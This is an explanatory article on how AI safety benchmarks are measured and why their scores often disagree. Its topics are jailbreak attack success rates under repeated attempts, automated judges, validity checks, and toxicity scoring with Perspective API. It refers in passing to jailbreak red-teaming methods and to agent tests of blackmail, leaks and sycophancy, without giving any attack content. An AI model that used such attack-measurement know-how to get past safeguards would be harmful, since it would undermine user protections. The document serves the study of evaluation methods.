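Variation between repeated responses to the same prompt affects the overall score less than the verdicts on individual prompts, since changes in opposite directions partly cancel out. For one of the models, the verdict on a single response matched the verdict from repeated sampling 92.5% of the time. But labels were unstable for 89% of the 112 prompts about copyrighted material and for none of the 15 about self-harm. A dataset with many copyright prompts will therefore give less repeatable scores.

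### The number of attempts

An attack success rate usually counts prompts rather than attempts. Testers who try a prompt 50 times and get one harmful response may record that prompt as a success. If a model has a 2% chance of responding harmfully each time, the probability of at least one harmful response in K independent attempts is 1 − 0.98^K, or about 64% for 50 attempts.

| Attempts per prompt | Attack success rate |
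|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 200 | 98% |

In a well-cited comparison, Huang and others reported a success rate of 89% for their new attack method and 31% for an older one. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the new method generated 392 responses to each prompt and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while the older method generated only one. The two percentages measure different things, so they can't show which method is better.

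Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much repetition alone can do by sending the 160 unmodified prompts from Chu's comparison to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with settings that made its answers more varied. At least one response counted as harmful for 83% of the prompts. In Chu's comparison, the best of the 17 attack methods had reached 88% on that model with about 50 attempts, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they give good reason to doubt that the more elaborate methods added much.

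Both ways of counting are acceptable. Counting a single attempt is closer to what happens when someone asks once, while counting many shows more of what a persistent person could achieve. Readers need to know which one a paper reports, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that definitions were often ambiguous and that the published code often left out the calculation.

### The judge

Two judges can give the same responses very different scores. *MUSE* (2026), a platform for safety testing, had GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 judge the same 190 conversation turns with identical instructions. GPT-4o counted 12.1% as full compliance and GPT-5.2 counted 4.7%.

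If a judge were equally strict with every model, the scores would shift but the ranking would usually survive. Chouldechova and colleagues show what happens when it isn't. Suppose two models each give 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses, and the judge is right 80% of the time for both. These counts fit their example:

| | Harmful responses flagged | Harmless responses flagged | Attack success rate |
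|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 38 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 46% |
| Second model | 45 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 60% |

The two models are equally safe, but their scores differ by 14 points. The judge's overall accuracy is the same for both models, so reporting it would not reveal the problem.

In practice, the gap between two judges' scores varies from model to model. Beyer and colleagues applied two popular judges to about 5.3 million responses from 25 models under ten kinds of attack. The StrongREJECT judge gave lower attack success rates than HarmBench's, as expected from its stricter definition, but the gap varied widely, reaching 24 percentage points for some models and 25 for some attacks. The responses had no human labels, so the study can't show which judge was more accurate.

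Both an automated judge and human reviewers rated the responses of o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to StrongREJECT's harmful prompts. The automated judge rated 87.5% of o1's responses and 78.9% of Claude's as safe, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p ≈ 0.004). The human reviewers rated 92% and 90% as safe, a difference that chance could easily produce (p ≈ 0.38). The automated judge had underestimated the share of safe responses for both models, but by much more for Claude.

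*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with 6,642 human labels and found that their accuracy often fell close to chance. People labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out the plain refusals that any judge should recognise, so the four judges would do better on a full set of responses. But the attack success rate counts flagged responses, so errors on them directly affect the score.

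Such errors distort scores more when an attack gets repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 392 responses to a prompt 98% of the time. A model that never complied could then have an attack success rate of 98%. Real errors are probably less independent than that, but the study found that false alarms raised the scores of attacks based on heavy sampling the most.

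The reliability of a score also depends on the kind of harm being tested. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that language models used as judges are better at recognising explicit harm, such as violence, than at recognising unsafe financial advice. Adding finance questions to a test could therefore make the test broader but its scores less reliable.

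*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimated how much uncertainty comes from each part of the scoring process. Three models judged 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, MLCommons' later safety benchmark. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the estimated safety score. Another 29% came from differences in how particular responses or wordings of the instructions affected each judge's scores. Wording on its own accounted for less than 0.5%.

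Ordinary standard errors, which leave out these sources of error, were 53% to 70% too small in Messing's tests on safety and political ideology. Adding prompts doesn't solve this, because the same judge scores all of them. If the standard error in the 1,000-prompt example were 53% too small, the interval of 3 to 9 points would widen to about 0 to 12. Part of the judge's error would cancel out if the same judge scored both models, but not if the two scores came from different papers. Messing projects that using three judges and three wordings would roughly halve the error, at nine times the cost. These estimates rest on three judges and 36 prompts, so the exact percentages could change with other judges.

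Naming the model behind a safety judge isn't enough to tell readers how it scores. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) compared seven judges, and two that ran on the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, barely agreed more than chance would predict (kappa = 0.033). Two others ran on models from different companies and agreed much more (kappa = 0.668). These judges used different instructions and scoring methods, so the results don't contradict Messing's finding that wording hardly matters, which came from rewording instructions without changing the criteria.

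A benchmark can remove some of these differences by testing every model with the same underlying requests, judges and criteria. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) did this for eight open models, with and without known kinds of attack. On average, unsafe responses rose from 11.1% without attacks to 18.7% with them, which is a more meaningful comparison than one between two papers. But the automated judges tended to flag safe responses as unsafe, and three models appeared safer under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues could not tell whether those models were robust or the judges had misread their responses. The benchmark also has 24 requests for each type of hazard, so one response changes a model's score for that hazard without attacks by about four percentage points.

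### Combining the results

After judging the responses, a group has to combine its judgments into one score. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the 210 benchmarks rely mainly or entirely on the share of responses that pass or fail. This method counts a mildly insulting reply and detailed help with a violent crime as one failure each. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish degrees of severity, and only 14 of those justify their grades, for example by citing earlier research or industry standards. The other 22 rely on their makers' own judgment or a language model's ratings, or give no reason.

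Failures also matter more if people often make the kind of request that causes them. To account for this, Yu and colleagues propose a simple formula:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × real-world prevalence

The first factor is the share of test prompts the model did not refuse, and the second is the share of real conversations that contain that kind of content. The example combines Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rates on AIR 2024, a benchmark based on government rules and company policies, with prevalence figures from WildChat, a collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations.

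| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Printed result | Result from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.0005 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.0014 | 0.00007 | 0.00007 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.806 | 0.0079 | 0.0115 | 0.0015 |
| Sexual content | 0.848 | 0.0593 | 0.0012 | 0.0090 |

Two of the printed results do not match the formula. For violence, 0.194 × 0.0079 is about 0.0015, and for sexual content, 0.152 × 0.0593 is about 0.0090. The paper's appendix gives refusal rates of 0.806 for sexual content and 0.848 for violence, and with those rates the formula gives 0.0115 and 0.0012, respectively. The main table therefore appears to have swapped the refusal rates and the results between the two categories, but not the prevalence figures.

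The error reverses the example's most striking comparison, because the main table makes violence look about ten times as frequent as sexual content. The general argument holds, since similar refusal rates still lead to very different estimates. The estimates are rough, though. A model should refuse all of the benchmark's prompts, but it may have no reason to refuse much of the sexual content in real conversations. Yu and colleagues present the calculation as an illustration and acknowledge that WildChat is not a representative sample.

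They also write that the adjustment preserves the ranking of models. That is true within one category, where every model's failure rate is multiplied by the same number, but the ranking on a combined score can depend on how the categories are weighted. In the appendix, Claude 3 Opus refuses an average of 85.1% of prompts across the four categories, slightly more than the 82.9% for Llama 3 8B. When the categories are weighted by prevalence, however, Llama does better. Its estimated frequency of failures is about 1.4%, compared with 2.0% for Claude, because it refused more of the sexual content.

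### Different measurements with the same name

Readers can't easily allow for these choices because the name of a score often doesn't identify them. Solanke examined the measures used in the catalogue of 195 safety benchmarks and found that familiar names often refer to quite different things.

| Name | What different benchmarks measure |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct moderation labels, correct short factual answers, or obedience to explicit rules |
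| Safety score | Whether a model withholds forbidden information, how safely it treats individual students, or a weighted rating of medical safety |
| Refusal rate | Refusals of harmful requests, refusals of harmless requests, or decisions not to answer when the evidence is uncertain |
| Attack success | All successful attacks, only distinct strategies that succeed, or successes graded by severity |

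A shared metric name is more misleading for refusal rates than for accuracy. Few people would compare accuracy on factual questions with accuracy on moderation labels, because the tasks are obviously different. But a high refusal rate is good if the requests are harmful and bad if they are harmless, so a reader who sees only the name can't tell whether higher is better.

A single test can also produce several scores with different names. NESSiE, a test of whether models share information only with those allowed to have it, measures how often a model is safe, how often it is helpful and how often it is both. All three scores come from the same pairs of cases and the same keyword matching, so good results on all three are not three independent pieces of evidence. The combined score is still useful because a model can't do well on it by always refusing.

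Solanke gives examples and rates how misleading each shared name is, but does not count how many of the 195 benchmarks have this problem, and acknowledges that a systematic count would strengthen the case. The examples show that a shared name is not enough to justify comparing scores, but they do not show how often researchers make comparisons on that basis alone.

A reader may have to check a benchmark's code to find out what a score means, and Solanke lists 137 of the 195 code repositories as stale. If the paper and code disagree about how many attempts count or which judge to use, there may be nobody left to say which version produced the published results. Inactive code can still document a fixed test well, though, and frequent changes could also make scores harder to compare.

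## Whether safety tests measure safety

Suppose every research group used the same prompts, settings and judge, and noise was negligible. Their results would agree, but this would show only that they had measured the same thing. If the invented privacy test, with its question about the flatmate's messages, actually measured how well a model reads English, ten groups could run it and all reach the same wrong conclusion about privacy.

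### Convergent and discriminant validity

Social scientists look for this problem by comparing tests. A test has convergent validity if it agrees with other tests of the same construct, and discriminant validity if it doesn't agree too closely with tests of different constructs.

Suppose a second group writes its own privacy test, and someone runs both privacy tests, a bias test and a reasoning test on 50 models. The table below gives invented Spearman correlations, which compare how two tests rank the models. The correlation is 1 if the two orders are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

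| | Privacy test A | Privacy test B | Bias test | Reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy test A | 1 | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Privacy test B | 0.78 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Bias test | 0.12 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.74 |
| Reasoning test | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 1 |

The two privacy tests rank the models similarly, and their rankings are only weakly related to those of the other tests, as they should be. The bias test fails the discriminant check because it ranks the models much as the reasoning test does, so it may measure reasoning rather than bias.

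A test can pass both checks and still be invalid. The privacy tests could agree because the second group copied the first group's prompts, or because the same model judged both. Campbell and Fiske, who introduced this approach in 1959, therefore also checked whether tests of different constructs agree merely because they use the same method.

### Fifty-six benchmarks compared

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied these checks to 56 benchmarks and 53 models in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They took the benchmarks mainly from the *SafetyPrompts* catalogue and from HELM, a large benchmark study led by Stanford researchers. The models came from 31 families, and the open ones ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters.

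Papers differ in how they describe what their benchmarks measure, so the researchers first assigned each benchmark a broad concept. Four concepts concern ability: reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation. Seven concern safety: refusal of harmful requests, over-refusal (rejecting harmless ones), detection of unsafe text, bias, ethics, privacy and unsafe behaviour.

They then dropped eight benchmarks. On four, the best models scored almost the same as the median one, and on the other four, scores depended too much on the format of the answer. The remaining 48 consist of 17 ability benchmarks and 31 safety benchmarks, according to the appendix. (The paper gives 17 and 39 for the original 56, but six of the eight discarded benchmarks tested ability, so the original split must have been 23 and 33.)

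The main analysis compared the rankings of models on every pair of benchmarks. A second analysis used answers to individual questions from 37 benchmarks. It assumed that the probability of a correct or safe answer depends on a model's trait, θ, and the difficulty of the question, b:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A model has a 50% chance of succeeding on a question whose difficulty equals its trait, and about an 88% chance if its trait is two units higher. For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers fitted one version with a single trait per model and another with a separate trait for each benchmark. They compared how well the two versions predicted held-back answers. If both benchmarks measure the same thing, separate traits shouldn't improve the predictions much.

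Safety benchmarks for the same concept agreed with each other less than ability benchmarks did, with an average correlation 0.29 lower. For refusal, detection and bias, correlations were often close to zero or negative. Using separate traits improved the AUC of the predictions by 0.032 for safety benchmarks with the same concept, compared with 0.012 for ability benchmarks. Both gains are small, but the larger gain for safety is consistent with the lower agreement in rankings.

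The evidence is stronger for some concepts than for others. Only three benchmarks cover detection, so that result rests on three pairs. One benchmark labels toxic online comments and another labels unsafe content, so it is unsurprising that they differ. Refusal has ten benchmarks and 45 pairs, but nine of those pairs involve a multiple-choice test whose results are unlike the rest. The refusal tests with free answers mostly grouped together, so they probably agree better than the overall result suggests.

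Desai and colleagues also found that scoring method was a better predictor of which benchmarks agreed than the concept being tested, especially when a language model was the judge. However, this comparison covered only reasoning, comprehension and refusal. Every benchmark judged by a model tested refusal, and only one refusal test was scored another way, so the effects of method and concept are hard to separate.

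Scores for gender bias and racial bias from the same benchmark agreed much more closely than scores for gender bias from two different benchmarks. The average correlations differed by 0.72. A developer could therefore get quite different rankings for "gender bias" depending on which benchmark it chose.

Some tests passed the discriminant check. Refusal and over-refusal, both scored so that higher is better, had an average correlation of −0.42. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, which is why researchers introduced separate over-refusal tests.

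BBQ did worse, although it came closest to a continuous public record of safety results across companies. Its accuracy score agreed more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, by an average of 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't contain enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons poorly. Desai and colleagues list BBQ accuracy as the only bias result in the releases of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and as one of two for Claude Opus 4.6. Higher accuracy in these releases could come from better reading, with no change in how the models treat people. BBQ also has a separate bias score, which this finding doesn't cover.

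The gap between safety and ability tests appeared in both older and newer models, and was wider among models released from October 2024 on. The meaning of the gap is less certain. A concept such as bias may include several behaviours that need not vary together, so two valid tests of it could disagree. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which combines five separate signs of a newborn's health. They didn't remove the effect of general ability, which can make tests of different concepts agree. Weak agreement is therefore a reason to examine a test but not enough to reject it, though it does show that one bias score can't substitute for another.

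### Safety scores that follow general ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, had earlier asked whether models do better on safety tests simply because they are more capable. Their main analysis covered 26 chat models and 12 ability tests, including school mathematics and medical questions. They rescaled the results of each test to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then combined them into one score:

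capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z is a model's rescaled result on a test and w is that test's weight. The weights came from principal component analysis, which chooses them to spread the models' combined scores as widely as possible while keeping the sum of the squared weights at 1. The combined score accounted for 70.8% of the variation across the 12 tests. The researchers then calculated its Spearman correlation with each safety test, scored so that higher always means safer.

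| What the safety test covers | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Questions about long texts (QuALITY) | 0.89 |
| Moral knowledge (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
| Discrimination in decisions (Discrim-Eval) | 0.33 |
| Social bias in ambiguous questions (BBQ) | −0.37 |
| Resistance to three kinds of jailbreak | −0.28 to −0.43 |
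| Avoiding sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lack of hazardous knowledge (WMDP) | −0.81 to −0.88 |

QuALITY is on the list because researchers use it to study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. Scores on bias and jailbreak tests did not, and more capable models did worse on sycophancy and hazardous knowledge. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. TruthfulQA, the most common open safety dataset in the 2024 model releases, is an obvious candidate for safetywashing. Desai and colleagues classified it as a test of knowledge.

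How researchers score a test can matter as much as its subject. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. One measure of it, the Brier score, also rewards correct answers, and its correlation with accuracy was 0.96. On the same questions, a measure of only the mismatch between confidence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.20. BBQ shows a similar split, with a correlation with capability of 0.77 on questions where the text supplies the answer. Desai and colleagues averaged those questions with the ambiguous ones, which probably helps explain why their BBQ accuracy score resembled a reasoning test.

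Later evidence supports part of the argument. Desai and colleagues found that tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with ability tests than with tests of other safety concepts, but by an average of only 0.04. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared up to 22 models on tests for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. Capability, measured by two tests of knowledge, correlated at 0.60 with success at ordinary tasks but at 0.08 with resistance to jailbreaks. Its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44 for 21 models, but −0.16 after the researchers added newer ones. The difference between the last two figures could easily be due to chance.

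These correlations depend on which models researchers include. In the discussion below *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a 2024 summary by adamk, Ren and colleagues, a reader pointed out that more capable models tend to be newer, so their developers may also have done more safety work on them. A correlation could then reflect the history of AI development rather than a flaw in the test. One of the researchers, adamk, agreed that the correlations don't establish causation and may not hold for later models.

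A more basic reply is that capable models may really be safer in some respects. Someone who asks a chatbot which medicines are dangerous to take together benefits from a correct answer, whether it comes from safety research or a larger model. Ren and colleagues accept that capability can improve properties such as truthfulness, but argue that overall risk need not fall, because the same progress gives models more hazardous knowledge.

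A high correlation between scores on a safety test and scores on ability tests is good evidence that the safety test adds little to what ability tests already show, and that a better score doesn't demonstrate progress in safety research. It is weaker evidence that the test fails to measure safety, because the kind of safety being tested may depend on ability. Ren and colleagues sometimes treat these as the same conclusion, which the correlations don't justify.

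### Different behaviours in one score

A single dataset can also mix several constructs. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter et al., 2026) examined the results of 81 models on HELM Safety, a set of safety tests from Stanford. Four of its datasets could plausibly measure whether models refuse harmful requests. On three of them, models passed 92% to 94% of the items on average, which leaves little room to tell current models apart. Only the HarmBench scores, which averaged 67%, varied enough for a closer analysis.

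A single tendency to refuse does not seem to explain the HarmBench results, because a statistical model with several traits predicts them better than a model with one. Stewart and colleagues compared the models using log-loss, which is lower for better predictions and penalises confident mistakes heavily. The best one-trait model scored 0.322, while a model with separate traits for direct requests, requests embedded in longer contexts and requests for copyrighted text scored 0.258.

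The copyright items differed most from the others, probably because reproducing a text depends partly on whether the model has memorised it. They make up 100 of the 398 items analysed. A model that passed all of them and 56% of the rest would score 67%, the same as a model that passed none of them and 90% of the rest. Someone worried about violence or chemical weapons could reasonably prefer the second model. Without the copyright items, separating direct requests from embedded ones still improved the predictions, but only from 0.293 to 0.278. The evidence that the test measures several traits is therefore strongest for copyright. It also applies to HELM Safety's version of HarmBench, which uses two language models as judges instead of the original scoring program.

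Tests for agents show similar problems. Wang, Han and colleagues compared three of them on the same 18 models and found considerably different rankings. The small Llama 3.1 8B came first on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but last at recognising harmless records on R-Judge. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt as safe, so a model can do well because it is incompetent. On R-Judge, a program that labelled every record unsafe would score an F1 of 0.69, better than five of the 21 models tested.

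*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) also found conflicting rankings on four such tests. Of the 40 agent benchmarks it classifies, 24 measure safety but not usefulness, so an agent that does nothing could get an excellent score on them.

After adjusting for capability, Wang, Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between models' scores on AgentHarm and their scores on StrongREJECT prompts combined with jailbreaks. This is encouraging because both tests measure whether models help with harmful requests, and convergent validity requires such tests to agree. The estimate comes from 19 models, and its 95% interval runs from 0.17 to 0.97.

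### When many studies share a flawed test

Comparing tests with one another can't reveal a weakness they all share. Yu and colleagues found that 170 of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed test only risks their makers defined in advance, and 143 use single-turn exchanges. If harmful behaviour appears only after a long conversation, most of these tests could give consistent results and still miss it.

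The most widely reused prompts share a weakness. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, found that AdvBench and HarmBench rely on conspicuously alarming wording, which makes models look safer than they are. Testing more models on these datasets would add results without correcting this error.

Studies that use the same toxicity scorer can share its errors, and averaging their results doesn't remove those errors. Suppose a flaw raises every score on a shared test by 10 points, and each study also has a random error with a standard deviation of 6 points. Averaging nine independent studies reduces that standard deviation to 6 / √9 = 2 points, but the average is still 10 points too high. Readers would see nine similar results and become more confident in a wrong figure.

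Separate tests would avoid some shared errors, but researchers could no longer compare results directly. A shared test also makes flaws easier to find. Stewart and colleagues could examine HarmBench across 81 models because HELM Safety publishes each model's result on every item. Other researchers can use the same records to report the copyright results separately without running the models again, but they can't learn from them how a model behaves on requests the test didn't include.

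## How changing tools and vanishing data make results unrepeatable

Researchers can correct a flawed test only if they can run it again. To repeat a toxicity measurement, they need the same texts, the same labels, the same version of the scoring tool and the same threshold (the score above which a text counts as toxic).

Suppose a group collected 10,000 tweets about islanders in 2019 and used a tool to score each one's toxicity from 0 to 1. It counted scores above 0.5 as toxic and found 2,000 such tweets, or 20%. Annotators agreed that 1,500 of these were toxic, so the tool's precision was 75%. A second group now tries to repeat the study. These invented results show what this group might find if only one thing has changed.

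| What has changed | Toxic tweets | All tweets | Share toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,000 | 10,000 | 20% |
| The second group uses a threshold of 0.7 | 1,200 | 10,000 | 12% |
| The tool's developer has retrained it | 1,100 | 10,000 | 11% |
| Only 40% of the toxic tweets and 60% of the others are still online | 800 | 5,600 | 14% |

A reader who saw only the percentages might think the first group had made a mistake. If the tool has closed, the second group can't produce a comparable percentage. It would also struggle to check the 75% precision, because the old labels are useless if nobody can read the tweets, and new annotators might apply different guidelines.

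Toxicity research has run into all of these problems, and much of it depended on one tool, Perspective API.

### What Perspective API measured

Jigsaw launched Perspective API in 2017 to help websites moderate comments. The project grew out of a meeting with women whom the Gamergate campaign had harassed online, according to *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021). *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the API processed 500 million requests a day at its peak.

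A user sends a short text and receives scores from 0 to 1 for toxicity and five narrower attributes: severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, profanity and threat. The tool scores each text without the conversation around it, so a joke between friends gets the same score as an identical remark from a hostile stranger. It also scores only the first 501 characters, a limit not mentioned in Jigsaw's documentation.

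Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Rieder and Skop quote different wording from the instructions given to the crowd workers who labelled its training data, in which a toxic comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". Hartmann and colleagues point out that a comment must meet both conditions under the public definition but only one under the instructions.

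Under the instructions, the remark about islanders who are too lazy to run a bus on time is toxic if it is rude, even if every islander in the discussion would laugh and stay. A polite but very long lecture on bus timetables could also count. Researchers who quoted the public definition therefore described a narrower category than the one the crowd workers labelled.

The scores are also easy to misread. At least ten crowd workers rated each comment on a four-point scale, and Jigsaw combined their ratings into one label. The score estimates how likely a reader is to find a comment toxic, not how toxic it is. Jigsaw also normalised the scores on a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. Suppose a score of 0.7 meant exactly a 70% chance on that dataset, or odds of 7 to 3. On a site where 1% of comments are toxic, the same evidence would give odds of

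(7 / 3) × (1 / 99) ≈ 0.024

or a probability of about 2%. A threshold therefore means different things on different sites, yet Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers often chose one, such as 0.7, without reporting it.

Researchers also documented errors in the scores themselves. In Jigsaw's own early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2025) found that a platform relying on Perspective would moderate four times as many tweets in German as in English translation. Outsiders could measure such differences but not explain them, because Jigsaw had not documented who the annotators were or fully described the training data.

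Some of the poor results came from using Perspective to measure something other than toxicity. In one study of congressional tweets, no threshold on its toxicity score gave an F1 above 0.33 against human labels of political incivility. Jigsaw had not designed the score to measure incivility, so the result is better evidence about the common research practice of using it that way than about how well Perspective detects toxicity.

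### Retraining without version numbers

Jigsaw retrained its models regularly. It numbered at least some early releases, including a sixth version of the toxicity model in August 2018, but users could not request an older version. The scores come with no version identifier. Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group but warned that it could not announce them all.

Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured how this affected published results. They started with RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentences from the web. Its makers had used Perspective to select 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scoring range, then split each sentence into a prompt and a continuation. In February 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same sentences with Perspective.

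| Toxicity score of the full sentence | Published in 2020 | Rescored in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 25,000 | 48,600 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 25,000 | 25,796 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 25,000 | 19,719 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 25,000 | 5,228 |

The number of prompts labelled toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Pozzobon and colleagues report this as a net reduction of 49%, although those two counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went from non-toxic to toxic. The texts and the threshold of 0.5 were the same, so the drop came from changes in the tool.

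Many of the new scores were probably better. Prompts that stopped counting as toxic often contained words such as "black" and "white", and some of the largest drops were for prompts with foreign names or technical terms such as "Bitcoin". Jigsaw had good reason to fix such errors, and it also has to retrain the tool to catch new slurs. But even an improved tool breaks the comparison with older results unless researchers can still run the old version.

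The update also affected HELM, which includes a toxicity test based on these prompts. HELM's researchers had each model continue the same 1,000 prompts five times and used Perspective to score the continuations. They added models over several months, so the ranking mixed scores from before and after an update. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the continuations for all 37 models in April 2023, the share that counted as toxic changed for 13 models, and 24 moved in the ranking.

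In the HELM ranking, which was only about six months old, OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd as its share of toxic continuations fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. First place is the least toxic. Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, dropped three places although its share stayed at 10.1%.

The number of rank changes makes the effect look larger than it was, because many models were almost tied. GPT-J dropped two places when its share rose from 8.5% to 8.6%. The least toxic models stayed near the top, so someone looking for a low-toxicity model would have made much the same choice from either ranking.

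Researchers often took the published labels for the prompts and scored only the new continuations, so a single result combined two versions of the tool. In tests of five older models, this made the models look less toxic than when one version scored everything. This is probably because many prompts with an old "toxic" label scored as harmless under the new version, and harmless prompts tend to draw milder continuations.

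The same thing happened in research on making models less toxic. A paper on one such method, UDDIA, compared its scores with other methods' scores copied from a 2021 paper. One measure was expected maximum toxicity, the highest score among 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over all prompts. A few months after the UDDIA paper appeared, the method's result on this measure had fallen from 33.2% to 23.6%, and Jigsaw had made no announcement that explained the change. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored every method, UDDIA looked more toxic relative to the others than it had in the original paper.

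Pozzobon and colleagues could correct these comparisons because HELM and other projects had published their models' continuations, and UDDIA's researchers shared theirs. If a paper reports only a toxicity percentage, nobody can rescore the texts behind it. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmarks also keep a fixed set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model, which would reveal an unannounced update to the scoring tool.

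### One tool for labels, filtering and grading

To find out how much research depended on Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues searched three literature databases and followed citations from the datasets they were archiving. They identified 241 papers that used or studied Perspective.

| Main use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| As a system to compare with other classifiers | 83 |
| To evaluate language models | 61 |
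| To measure toxicity in social science research | 50 |
| To filter training text | 29 |
| As the subject of a critique | 18 |

The total is probably too low, because the researchers could not obtain the full text of 57 papers they wanted to check. The classification by type of use is less certain than the total, because when a language model classified the papers as a check, it matched the human decisions on type only 80.3% of the time, compared with 97.2% on whether to include a paper.

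Perspective's errors can affect findings about other subjects in the 140 papers that used it for evaluation, social science or filtering, whereas the 83 comparisons treat a bad score as a finding about Perspective itself.

Perspective's errors are hardest to notice when researchers use it at several stages of building a model. They may use its scores as training labels, use it to remove toxic text from the training data, and then use it to grade the finished model. Suppose a developer has 10,000 texts, of which 1,000 are harmful. Perspective flags 700 of the harmful texts and 200 harmless ones, and the developer removes all 900. Of the remaining 9,100 texts, 300 (3.3%) are harmful. If the developer checks the filtered data with Perspective again, it flags nothing, so the data appears free of harmful text.

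A model trained on this data may learn to write the kinds of harmful text that Perspective misses. If Perspective is also used to score the model's answers, it will probably miss them again, and the model will look safer than it is. The 200 harmless texts also stay out of the training data. Perspective disproportionately flags African American English and texts by or about LGBTQ+ people, so the model may have been trained on too few of these to handle them well, and a toxicity score wouldn't show this.

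Hartmann and colleagues describe this loop from published examples, including filtering at Google and DeepMind, and acknowledge that they did not measure how much it amplifies errors. Their counts also don't show how many models went through every stage. Researchers can escape the loop by testing a model in another way. Xu and colleagues did this in a 2021 study and found that making models less toxic could make them serve minority groups less well.

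### What a shared tool made possible

Relying on a single tool also had advantages. Perspective was free, fast and available in 18 languages, so small research groups could score millions of comments just as large ones could. Two groups that used the same version and threshold could compare toxicity rates without first reconciling their annotation guidelines. HELM could rank 37 models on one scale for the same reason. With version numbers, readers could have told which comparisons still held after Jigsaw retrained the model, and researchers could have kept using the same tool.

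Perspective was also unusually open for a commercial service. Jigsaw published research, code and datasets, including about two million comments for a public competition. It also released Perspective's annotation instructions, which allowed Rieder and Skop to study them. They call Perspective an exception among the moderation tools of large internet companies. Jigsaw itself published the finding about "I am a gay man", then ran a competition to reduce this kind of bias.

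Hartmann and colleagues warn that the amount of criticism Perspective received doesn't show it was worse than closed tools, whose faults are harder to find. In *HateDay*'s tests on random tweets, Perspective did better than most open-source models, although its scores were still low. Its history is therefore stronger evidence against depending on a tool that researchers can't preserve than against sharing a tool.

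### The shutdown and the archive

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of its toxicity-scoring service. Jigsaw handled requests for access and higher quotas only until February 2026, and it offers no direct help with moving to another tool. It attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a separate toxicity service. Once the service closes, researchers will no longer be able to repair old comparisons by rescoring the texts, as Pozzobon and colleagues did.

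Hartmann and colleagues have preserved part of the record. Between May and August 2026 they sent 77 public datasets to Perspective and obtained scores for 5.9 million of 6.2 million texts. Most of the failures were in languages that Perspective doesn't support, such as Turkish and Finnish. The datasets include RealToxicityPrompts, HateXplain, HatEval and Davidson's tweets. (Two of the 77 are second copies of other datasets in the archive, but they contain only about 13,000 texts.)

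The archive is most useful for comparing Perspective with its replacements. A team with a new classifier can run it on the same texts and see where the two classifiers disagree, or find the threshold at which both flag the same share of texts. Researchers can also study how Perspective changed, because RealToxicityPrompts, for example, now has scores from 2020, 2023 and 2026.

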